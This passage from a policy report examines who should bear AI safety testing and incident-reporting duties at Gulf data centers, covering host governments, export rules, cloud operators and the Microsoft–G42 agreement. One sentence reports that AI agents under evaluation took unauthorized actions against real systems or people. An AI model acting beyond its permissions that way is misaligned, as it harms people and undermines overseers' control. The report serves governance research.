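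### Saudi Arabia's proposal for data embassies

Saudi Arabia has proposed avoiding some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance that foreign law will apply in certain data centers. These would be data embassies, which are data centers in one country under the legal control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg set up the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The name is slightly misleading, because the host's law still applies inside an ordinary embassy, even though its police can't enter without permission. The Saudi proposal would replace much of the host's law.

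Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published the draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. It would create three types of "hub", and each could be a whole data center or a separate part of one. The law firm Clyde & Co compared them in *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

| Hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply | Agreement between governments |
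|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | The foreign government's | Required |
| Extended | An operator, for itself or its subscribers | The law of the country that signed the agreement | Required |
| Virtual | Customers of a provider based in Saudi Arabia | For customer content, the law of an approved country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Not necessarily |

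An extended hub would suit a safety rule quite well. If Oracle ran one near Riyadh under an agreement with Washington, American law would apply to the hub's services with Saudi consent, and the agreement could allow American inspectors into the building. The foreign government would also have to guarantee that the operator followed the relevant laws, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, so the United States would have to answer to Riyadh if Oracle broke them.

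The virtual hub is more worrying. Its "customer content" includes software and applications as well as data, so it would probably include a model that a tenant installed. If Humain had tenants from ten countries, the models in one building could come under ten sets of laws. If a tenant came from a country with no testing law, the law covering its model would include no testing duty. A model that Humain itself offered to customers probably wouldn't be customer content, so Saudi law would still apply to it.

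Saudi Arabia would keep some control. In a virtual hub, its authorities could act if they reasonably thought the content could be involved in a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state. That power seems broad enough to cover the hospital attack, but someone would have to tell the authorities about it first. The Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security. The law would then normally continue to apply for 120 days while customers moved their data elsewhere.

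Despite its name, the draft contains no rules for AI models, as CMS points out. It only determines whose law applies, so it would help with safety only where that law already required testing or reporting. For example, Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought it could let the European Union's AI Act apply in Saudi data centers.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was "not yet enacted" in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). CMS describes it as a draft that is not in force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a July survey of the kingdom's new AI and data rules, doesn't mention it, which is weak evidence that nothing had changed by then. One reason for the law may also have become less pressing. Analysts had expected it to help the kingdom get restricted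 American chips, but Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to ship the first 18,000 while the law was still a draft.

In January 2026, G42 launched its own "Digital Embassies" framework, which it said would let countries keep full legal authority over their data and AI systems wherever the machines were. G42 can't give up the UAE's jurisdiction by contract, so the plan relies on legal arrangements between governments, as Computer Weekly explained. If the UAE signs one, the drafters of a safety rule will need to read it before deciding whose inspectors can enter the part of the data center it covers.

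## Placing the duties on the host government

A safety duty on a host government would begin as a promise to another state. In an agreement with the United States, for example, the UAE could promise to tell Washington about serious incidents and to let nobody run a frontier model on its soil until the model has been tested for dangerous abilities. Emirati officials could leave the testing to others, but they would have to make sure it took place, and the UAE would answer to the United States if it didn't.

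Such an agreement binds the two states but not OpenAI or Oracle, so the UAE would then have to put the promise into its own law. It could quickly write conditions into each data center's license. A federal statute would take longer but would also cover sites already running and any later phases of the campus built elsewhere in the country.

The law would then need a regulator with the power to demand test results, enter buildings and impose fines. In the hospital case, OpenAI would send its incident report to this regulator, which could get Oracle's records, compare the two and pass a summary to Washington. The regulator should also inspect between incidents, or it would know only what the companies chose to report.

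If it turned out that nobody had tested the model, the US government would complain to the UAE government. The agreement should set out what happens next. For instance, the two sides might agree on a deadline for fixing the problem, and the United States might stop approving new chips if the UAE missed it.

### When a state answers for a private company

Without an agreement, a state usually isn't responsible in international law for what private companies do on its territory. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main exceptions in 2001. A state is responsible for its own agencies, for companies that exercise government powers, and for conduct that it directs or controls. Owning a company doesn't by itself make the state responsible for what the company does. If G42 ran an untested model for commercial reasons, the UAE wouldn't be responsible merely because its national security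 adviser controls the company. His two jobs would, however, make it easier to argue that the state had ordered G42 to run the model.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and dozens of sailors died. In 1949, the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and hadn't warned the ships, so it held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid them. By the same reasoning, the UAE might be responsible if its regulator knew that someone was using a model in Abu Dhabi to attack hospitals and didn't warn the countries concerned.

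That rule depends on what the host knows, and a government that monitors only customs records and power meters won't know about the attack. It might prefer not to find out. An agreement can remove ignorance as an excuse by requiring the host to collect incident reports.

Drafters also have to decide whether the host promises a result or an effort. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, an international tribunal chose effort. It said a state that sponsors a mining company must pass suitable laws and enforce them, but isn't automatically liable if the company causes damage anyway. The same standard seems fair for data centers. The UAE would break its promise if it never inspected anyone, but not if one tenant forged a test report that would have fooled a careful inspector. It could reasonably promise the result for its own ministries, because it controls them directly.

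### Tenants that American law doesn't reach

The best argument for this approach is that the host's law covers everyone on the site. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud have a presence in the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Suppose Alibaba Cloud rents machines in Dubai to a local company that installs an open Chinese model on them. The operator, the developer and the tenant are all non-American, and the chips might be too. Only the UAE has clear authority to order any of them to test that model or report what happens with it.

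A state's promise can also outlast the companies' involvement. OpenAI might give up its lease, Oracle might stop running the machines, and G42 may change substantially after April 2027. A duty that depended on one of their contracts would need renegotiating each time, whereas a UAE statute would also apply to their successors.

The weak point may be the US government. A host that has passed a law and hired inspectors in return for chips could find that a new American president does not care about either.

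### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international version of this approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies or individual AI projects. It would check whether a country's oversight of AI met international standards, while the country's own regulator would still supervise the companies. The proposal drew on the international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering.

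Participating states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to export specialized chips to that country. Certification could require a state to apply these restrictions, so that members couldn't profit by trading with countries outside the system.

The import ban could hurt the UAE badly if it covered online services. The plan to serve nearly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi fails if Germany, India and others won't accept AI services from there. These countries could apply this pressure without help from Washington.

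Certifying states is also less work and less intrusive, because the organization would audit one Emirati regulator instead of every operator and tenant in the country, and it wouldn't need to see a model's weights or a ministry's requests. But a country can have an excellent law and a regulator that never inspects anyone. To detect this, the auditors would have to ask for the test records of a few models running in the country.

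A harder problem arises when a model is trained in California and served from Abu Dhabi, because it passes through two jurisdictions. If the United States didn't meet the standard, a strict reading of the rules would require the UAE to refuse American models, and it is very hard to imagine the UAE doing that.

### Making chips depend on joining

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. He thought those rules could develop from four duties on companies: telling the government before a frontier training run, explaining how they protect the model, reporting large data centers and large foreign computing jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. In time, regulators might also inspect data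 centers and decide whether a developer could release a risky model.

The threat is credible because few companies can make the chips. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. However, he assumed that frontier AI would keep needing enormous training runs. If most models arrive in the Gulf already trained, his first duty would rarely apply there, so a Gulf version should begin with his last duty and require test results for any frontier model that a company wants to run there.

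A Biden administration rule sorted countries into three tiers of access to chips and gave the middle tier, which included the Gulf states, a limited supply. The White House offered to double a country's allowance if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with America's. This came close to the bargain Belfield had in mind, but it covered guarding chips and models, not testing them.

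The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop it, days before companies had to comply, and then made large chip deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE without publishing their main terms, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that Washington could still make continued access to chips depend on commitments from the Gulf states, since only the United States could supply advanced chips in large numbers. Washington lost much of that opportunity with the UAE in July 2026, when the Commerce Department let approved buyers there import chips without individual licenses.

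### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia have now

The UAE would have little to build on. It has no AI-specific legislation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, only guidance such as a 2022 ethics guide. It also has a 2024 charter of 12 ethical principles, which another firm, Latham & Watkins, describes as non-binding. In October 2026, Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, still described AI legislation as an opportunity for the country, and she wanted such legislation to divide responsibility among the developers, operators and users of AI systems.

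*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic review of the laws, official guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Up to July 30, 2026, it found UAE documents addressing the assessment of large-scale risks, testing and prohibited uses, but none that required anyone to report a serious AI incident. The testing material applied only to particular sectors.

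The study recorded a gap only after a search of every type of official source, and an outside expert then checked the results for each country. It left out defense and national security rules, which governments often don't publish. That omission matters for the UAE, where the national security adviser controls the main AI company. The study also didn't cover duties to report near misses, so the UAE could in theory have one.

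Its position isn't unusual. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents in Canada or Switzerland either, and no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union had a binding rule requiring model developers to test their models. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Saudi Arabia wasn't in the sample.

The UAE now has an obvious candidate for the regulator. On June 14, 2026, it announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports to the Cabinet and absorbs three existing bodies, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The Authority can propose laws, set standards and build international partnerships. But its announced compliance role covers federal entities, not companies such as G42, OpenAI and Oracle. The UAE would probably have to give it new powers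 before it could inspect a data center or fine anyone for skipping a test.

The UAE's data protection law shows how long this could take. The country passed it in 2021, but by June 2026 it still hadn't issued the detailed rules, including those on how companies must report data breaches, or clearly chosen a body to supervise private companies. If an AI law went the same way, the UAE could truthfully tell Washington that it had legislated, but five years after the law passed, nobody at Stargate would know where to send a report.

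The UAE has done much better in its financial free zones, which are districts with their own commercial laws and courts. Morgan Lewis describes active data protection commissioners in a Dubai zone and an Abu Dhabi zone who issue decisions and impose penalties. A similar commissioner for AI data centers might be quicker to set up than a national system. But the UAE would have to give this office authority over every large site, or operators could avoid it by building outside the zone.

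Saudi Arabia seems to rely on guidance too. The Saudi Data and AI Authority oversees the national AI strategy and has published voluntary ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI. The draft Global AI Hub Law, which provides for data embassies, wouldn't add a testing duty. Unlike the UAE, the kingdom would also have to decide whether any such duty covered foreign customers' models in a virtual hub, where the customers' home law would normally apply.

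### What the Gulf states have signed

The UAE has signed several technology agreements with the United States and its allies, but none of the published ones requires anyone to test a model. Most belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions frontier models as one part of this chain. The members promise to cooperate on investment, fair competition and protecting sensitive technology, and they want to build "trusted" data centers, but the declaration doesn't mention tests or incidents.

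In a second declaration, from June 2026, nearly three dozen countries committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A host that signed it could still require safety tests by law, but companies opposed to the tests could cite the declaration in their objections.

The newest agreement is the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026. The UAE and Qatar signed it with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*), but Saudi Arabia did not. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology that a hostile actor might steal or buy, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms (Times of Oman, 2026, *US,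 India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*).

The theft of a model's weights from Abu Dhabi would clearly be the kind of loss the signatories want to prevent, and they have promised to enforce their national policies against it more strongly. The declaration would not cover the hospital attack, in which a paying customer used the model.

The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence". The UAE, the United States and Britain could use that group to agree on a common incident report without negotiating a new treaty. But another group, on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", may well oppose new duties.

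Britain has a separate plan that covers incidents directly. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Saudi Arabia is a G20 member and could join from the start. The UAE isn't a member, but it has attended as a guest in several years, so Britain could invite it and ask it to sign too. A set of principles would still leave each country to write its own law and choose its own regulator.

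There may be some support for this in Abu Dhabi, though the evidence here is a newspaper editorial, not a government position. *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National three days after the San Francisco signing, called a multinational approach to regulation essential.

### The host as owner, customer and regulator

The UAE would be overseeing its own companies. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council develops and implements the emirate's AI rules, according to Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government*. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs the council, according to a guide to the country's AI institutions by the training company Directors' Institute. If the council became the regulator for Stargate, Sheikh Tahnoun would lead the body that inspects G42, a company he controls.

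The government is also becoming a very large customer for AI. In May 2026, the Cabinet set a target of moving at least half of government services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to GovConExec. If the regulator then learned that the model used by many of these services had a dangerous flaw, taking it offline might stop the government from issuing permits or paying benefits. A regulator that answered to the same Cabinet would be under pressure to call the flaw minor.

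A defender of host duties could reply that governments often regulate companies they own, and that the UAE has commercial reasons to regulate its own well. It wants foreign governments and businesses to trust its data centers with their work, and a hidden incident that later came out would scare them off. The UAE could also choose the new federal Authority as the regulator instead of Sheikh Tahnoun's council, which would help somewhat, although the UAE's president is Tahnoun's brother.

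I find this reply more convincing for testing than for reporting. Emirati officials have little reason to hide bad test results for a model made in California, and good reason to want those results before their ministries install the model. But an incident at a G42 cluster would embarrass people close to the regulator. So for clusters run by host-linked companies, the agreement should require that a short incident notice go to a second recipient outside the host state at the same time.

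### Whether the host could do the testing

A host regulator would also need people who know how to test a frontier model. Neither Gulf state was on Belfield's 2024 list of members of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Few people have these skills, and mistakes in testing can be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. An inexperienced team testing a model's hacking skills in Abu Dhabi could cause a similar incident.

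Britain is the best evidence that a host government can develop the expertise to test AI models. It has no frontier developer, yet it built an institute that developers allow to test their models. The UAE has money and some relevant staff, since the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, trains its own Falcon models. Those researchers would need to be independent of the officials who promote Falcon.

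The host doesn't need to repeat every test. It can forbid anyone to run a frontier model in the country without a test report, have an outside institute check some of the reports, and keep a small team that can understand them. That takes perhaps a few dozen specialists, and the UAE could hire some of them abroad. The regulator must have the power to stop a model when a report is missing or alarming. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every testing body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

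Most countries in that study have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can't license. The UAE is better placed because, although it can't license OpenAI to train a model in California, it can decide what runs in Abu Dhabi.

### Whether Washington would punish an ally

A host government's promise to the United States means little if the United States won't react when the host breaks it. The July 2026 export rule gives some reason to doubt that it would. The rule came a few months after the Iranian attacks on the Gulf, and it gave the UAE easier access to chips, some satellites and military equipment, and certain nuclear goods. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

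According to Morgan Lewis's summary, the Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its support for American security interests and its commitments to protect sensitive technology, but did not cite safety testing. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. There may be private commitments, but a safety regulator can't enforce them while they remain unpublished.

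Punishing the host government would also hurt American companies. If Washington stopped all chip shipments to the UAE over one untested model, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle would lose capacity they had already promised to customers, and they would lobby against the ban. Officials in Abu Dhabi know this, so the threat probably wouldn't deter them.

Pressure on the UAE has worked when it still needed something. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment and agreed to American monitoring while it was seeking chips. G42 will need many more chips, because Stargate UAE accounts for only 1 of the campus's 5 gigawatts, and operators replace chips every few years.

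An agreement could use this by tying safety to expansion. Chips for each new phase would need a new approval, which would lapse unless the UAE could show that its regulator was working. A host that broke its promise would then lose the approval unless officials in Washington acted to preserve it. G42's approval already lapses by default, ending in April 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it. The standing approvals for American companies and Emirati government agencies don't, so the United States would have to change the July rule to include them.

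Smaller penalties would be easier to use. The United States could publish a finding that the UAE had failed to inspect a site, or require an outside inspector there for a year. It could also withhold chips from that site only.

### The objection from sovereignty

An Emirati official might object to the whole arrangement. The UAE supplies the land and power, and an Emirati company pays for the buildings, but American companies train the models in California and decide when they are ready for sale. The official might ask why the UAE should be responsible if one of these models helps to attack a hospital. The United States has just led a group of countries in favoring growth over strict regulation, and almost no country outside Europe requires developers to test their models. The official might add that American chip policy changed completely in 2025 and again in 2026, so the UAE could accept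 foreign inspectors, expose its ministries' business and still lose its chips.

Much of the official's argument is right. The UAE didn't make the model and can't repair it, so holding only the host responsible would give the developer too little reason to be careful. The official also has good grounds to ask for a firm commitment in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips for as long as the UAE keeps its side of the agreement.

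The objection is weaker against a duty that the UAE writes into its own law and enforces through its own regulator. Nobody would enter a ministry without Emirati permission, and the summary sent to Washington could leave out what the ministry was using the model for. The official would probably find this easier to accept than having Washington order American companies in Abu Dhabi to test and report, with the UAE hearing about it afterward.

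## Placing the duties on the cloud operator

The US government could order Oracle to find out which frontier models run in each data center it operates abroad, refuse untested models, and report serious incidents to an American agency. It wouldn't need the UAE's permission, because Oracle is an American company.

The order would bind the American parent, which would use its control of its Emirati subsidiary to apply the same policy in Abu Dhabi. The subsidiary would write the terms into its contracts with tenants. For example, a tenant might have to hand over a test report before running a frontier model and tell the operator about any serious failure within a day. If it did neither, the subsidiary could suspend the tenant's access to the machines. If the subsidiary did not act on the breach, the US government could fine the parent.

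Cloud contracts already let operators act against some misuse. Amazon's cloud terms, for example, prohibit illegal and seriously harmful uses and let the company investigate suspected violations (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025). Operators occasionally enforce such terms against governments. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft needed the newspaper to know where to look, but said it then confirmed parts of the report from its own business records, without reading the ministry's data.

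The contracts can also have more layers than this. Microsoft says First Abu Dhabi Bank planned to move its work to Microsoft's Azure cloud and use a control platform that G42's subsidiary Core42 had built on top of it. If a bank like this buys its service from Core42, Microsoft has no contract with the bank. The terms must therefore require every customer to impose them on its own customers, or they won't bind anyone beyond the first reseller.

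Data centers run by American companies account for at least 48% of data center investment outside the United States, so a rule placing safety duties on these companies would cover a lot of computing. No such rule exists yet. The US government has mostly asked cloud operators to know who their customers are.

### Know-your-customer rules for the cloud

In 2009, the Commerce Department's BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

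In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme borrowed from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer that bought enough capacity to develop a frontier model, and would warn the government about risky customers. The government would adjust the threshold over time to keep ordinary customers out of the scheme. Egan and Heim also pointed out that an operator can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a company that has sold a chip can't easily get it back.

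The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers and report known cases of foreigners training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The department could also have barred certain foreign customers, or customers in certain countries.

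This reporting duty would have done little at Stargate UAE. Oracle would have had nothing to report about its main tenant, OpenAI, because OpenAI is American. The duty also covered training, while most of the work in the Gulf will probably be inference. If an Emirati company had trained a hacking model on Oracle's machines, Oracle might have had to send a report, but only after somebody had judged what the model could do. Lu notes that the draft didn't explain who would make that judgment or how.

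The proposal never became a rule. It rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one behind the training reports in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, and Lu still called it a draft that fall. The customer checks come from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could revive them more easily than the training reports.

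In its next attempt, the department offered operators something in return. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a program under which a preapproved data center abroad could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments had to approve each operator, and they looked for safeguards against diversion and, in the bureau's words, "misuse contrary to U.S. national security". Such misuse could reasonably include running an untested model that helps people attack hospitals. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Validated end users generally agree to on-site reviews by American officials too, so the program could have given inspectors the permission to enter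 that they lacked.

The program probably still exists, but it matters less in the UAE now. The July 2026 export rule lets Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and G42 import chips there without individual licenses, so they have little reason to apply.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrowed the agency's exemption for rented computing. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center anywhere now needs a license if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. If the data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must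 get the license.

The threshold is quite low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's GB300 completes about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is at least 40,000. That means 300 GB300s reach the threshold, and the first 100 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 50,000 of them.

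Those 300 chips would need more than ten years to pass 10^26 FLOP of training, so a safety rule with the same threshold would cover many tenants who could never train a frontier model. But the threshold may be too high for models that arrive already trained. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, and a single rack, though well below the threshold, can run a very large model for many users. A testing duty should therefore depend on which model a tenant runs, and computing capacity should determine only which tenants the operator must question.

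The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from renting chips they can't buy. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same danger. The rule requires data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but an Emirati or American tenant can run any model it likes, tested or not. The rule also deleted an export classification for model weights that was left over from the Biden administration's three-tier chip rule.

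The new rule treats an American headquarters as a safeguard. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worries about diversion, but it exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports. Placing safety duties on American operators relies on the same assumption.

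BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change. Data centers that already served the restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, to get a license if they want to continue serving them.

Congress has been considering a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Senator McCormick's office (2025), announcing the Senate version, argued that BIS had no authority to require a license when someone trains a model on rented chips. BIS has since partly worked around this limit by regulating the chips instead of the rental, though Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about earlier rentals contestable. The bill would give BIS a firmer legal basis. The advocacy group FDD Action was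 still urging Congress to pass it in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, is closer to an incident reporting rule. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026 to let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The reports would be voluntary, but the bill could help an operator that wants to warn the government and fears that the customer will sue.

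BIS has already put detailed cloud conditions into some chip licenses. Under its January 2026 policy on certain chip exports to China, exporters must list the intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. They must also verify customer checks and limits on moving model weights, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. If BIS can require a list of users, it could also require a list of the frontier models they run and a test report for each.

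### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

In the UAE, private commitments go further than these rules in some respects. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 made a binding agreement called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although neither the US nor the UAE government is a party to it.

The full text doesn't appear to be public. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) gives the most detail on how the partnership works. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and teams from Microsoft and G42 review progress every week. G42 and its affiliates refuse to do business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted people and companies.

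Microsoft did not name the committee's members or explain what they can do if they find a problem. They might be able to order G42 to cut off a customer, or only to write a report. If somebody used a model on G42's machines to attack a hospital, Microsoft might hear about it at the next weekly review. Neither company has publicly promised to tell the hospital's government, or any other, by a fixed deadline.

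The agreement does have terms on model behavior. Under it, G42 is adopting Microsoft's "responsible AI" policies, which include safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models. The policies also provide for red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft says this is meant to harden AI systems against probing and attacks. Such red teaming might cover the part of a safety test done with the safeguards on, but not the part done with them off.

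Enforcement depends mainly on Microsoft. It could go to court or, more realistically, threaten to withhold the Azure services that G42 has been moving its public cloud onto. But Microsoft owns part of G42, and Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, so Microsoft would lose money by punishing G42 and embarrass itself by exposing a failure. The two governments probably can't sue for a breach unless the agreement gives them that right. Microsoft has said that both governments oversee the agreement, which could mean anything from audits to an occasional briefing. Washington's best sanction is to remove G42 from the approved list for chips.

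### G42's controls on its own machines

G42 also has controls for the American chips it runs itself, which operate in its "Regulated Technology Environment", a secure computing system it developed under the guidance of both governments. G42 screens staff, limits who can access the buildings and networks, keeps regulated machines separate, and continuously monitors and logs what happens on them.

The "common operating picture" that G42 has discussed with Washington would add to this. It is part of an "assurance framework" that G42 announced in 2026, which would check where each chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorized.

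G42 hasn't explained how it will check locations. One method is to send a chip a message from a nearby server and time the signed reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 200 kilometers of the server. This could show that a chip is still near Abu Dhabi and hasn't been smuggled to China, but not what the chip is doing.

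The framework would also use cryptography to track computing use down to the level of "tokens". If these are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, the records could show how heavily someone was using a model, but not whether the text was a recipe or attack code. A signature can prove that nobody has changed a record since G42 signed it, but it can't prove that the record was true in the first place.

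The table separates the terms of these arrangements according to what they control.

| Term | Where it appears | What it concerns | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse customers on the US screening list | G42 company policy | Access | Only if the attacker is on the list |
| Screen staff and control entry | Regulated Technology Environment | Chips and access | None, unless the attacker stole the model |
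| Monitor and log activity | Regulated Technology Environment | Chips and access | May help trace the tenant afterward |
| Check where chips are | 2026 framework | Chips | None |
| Track computing use | 2026 framework | Chips, and perhaps workloads | May show which machines were busy |
| Write safety plans for training and deployment | Policies under the Microsoft agreement | Model behavior | Helps if the plans cover hacking |
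| Red-team AI systems | Policies under the Microsoft agreement | Model behavior | Helps if testers try to obtain attack code |

The terms on chips are much more specific than the terms on models. An auditor could check whether a chip is in Abu Dhabi, but without a list of the dangers G42 was supposed to test for, the auditor would have trouble deciding whether it had done enough red teaming.

### Testing a model the operator can't see

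A tenant that rents whole machines doesn't have to show the operator its model, so the operator can't test it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists seven safeguards for frontier AI, including resistance to attempts to bypass a model's refusals, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for testing before release. He argues that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for any of them.

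Operators could still act as gatekeepers without testing models themselves. Oracle could ask its tenant for a test report, check that an approved tester issued it, and refuse to host the model without one. Banks similarly ask for proof of insurance before lending money for a house.

A dishonest tenant could get around this by submitting the report for one model and running another. Ball writes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, so even an honest tenant's report could be out of date before the operator filed it. The rule would need to define which changes require a new test, and the tenant should be liable for a false declaration. Sealed execution could eventually let the operator confirm that the model matches the report.

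The objection doesn't apply when the operator itself offers the model. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to put G42's Arabic model Jais in Azure's catalog. A company that runs a model for its own customers can test it first, or pay someone to. Testing matters most for open models, and there the operator should carry the full duty, because it has chosen to sell access to a model that its developer may no longer control.

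Gatekeeping also fails if only some operators do it, because a tenant with a bad test report, or no report, could move from Oracle to an operator that doesn't ask for one.

### Monitoring and customer confidentiality

Cloud operators have promised customers not to look at their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and confidential computing to support that promise. Operators might therefore be unable to fulfill a duty to check what a model is doing unless they weakened these protections.

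Lu examines whether the US Constitution would allow such a duty. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies acting for their own reasons. American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. Several appeals courts have therefore treated a platform's own searches as private. Lu thinks the January 2024 cloud proposal would probably have complied with the Fourth Amendment for the same reason, since it applied only when a provider knew about a training run. A law that made operators search encrypted data could turn them into agents of the government. Forcing them to write decryption tools might also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech.

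She accepts reports of objective measurements, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long. This is a sensible limit, and it matches what operators can already see.

An operator can avoid a duty that depends on knowledge, though, by not looking. The 2024 proposal tried to prevent this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from willful blindness, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A better solution is to list the questions an operator must ask every large tenant. An operator that never asked which models a tenant planned to run would then be in breach, whatever it knew.

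Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. So if a program flags a suspicious workload, the operator should send the measurements to the regulator but leave the tenant's data alone until a court orders access or the tenant agrees.

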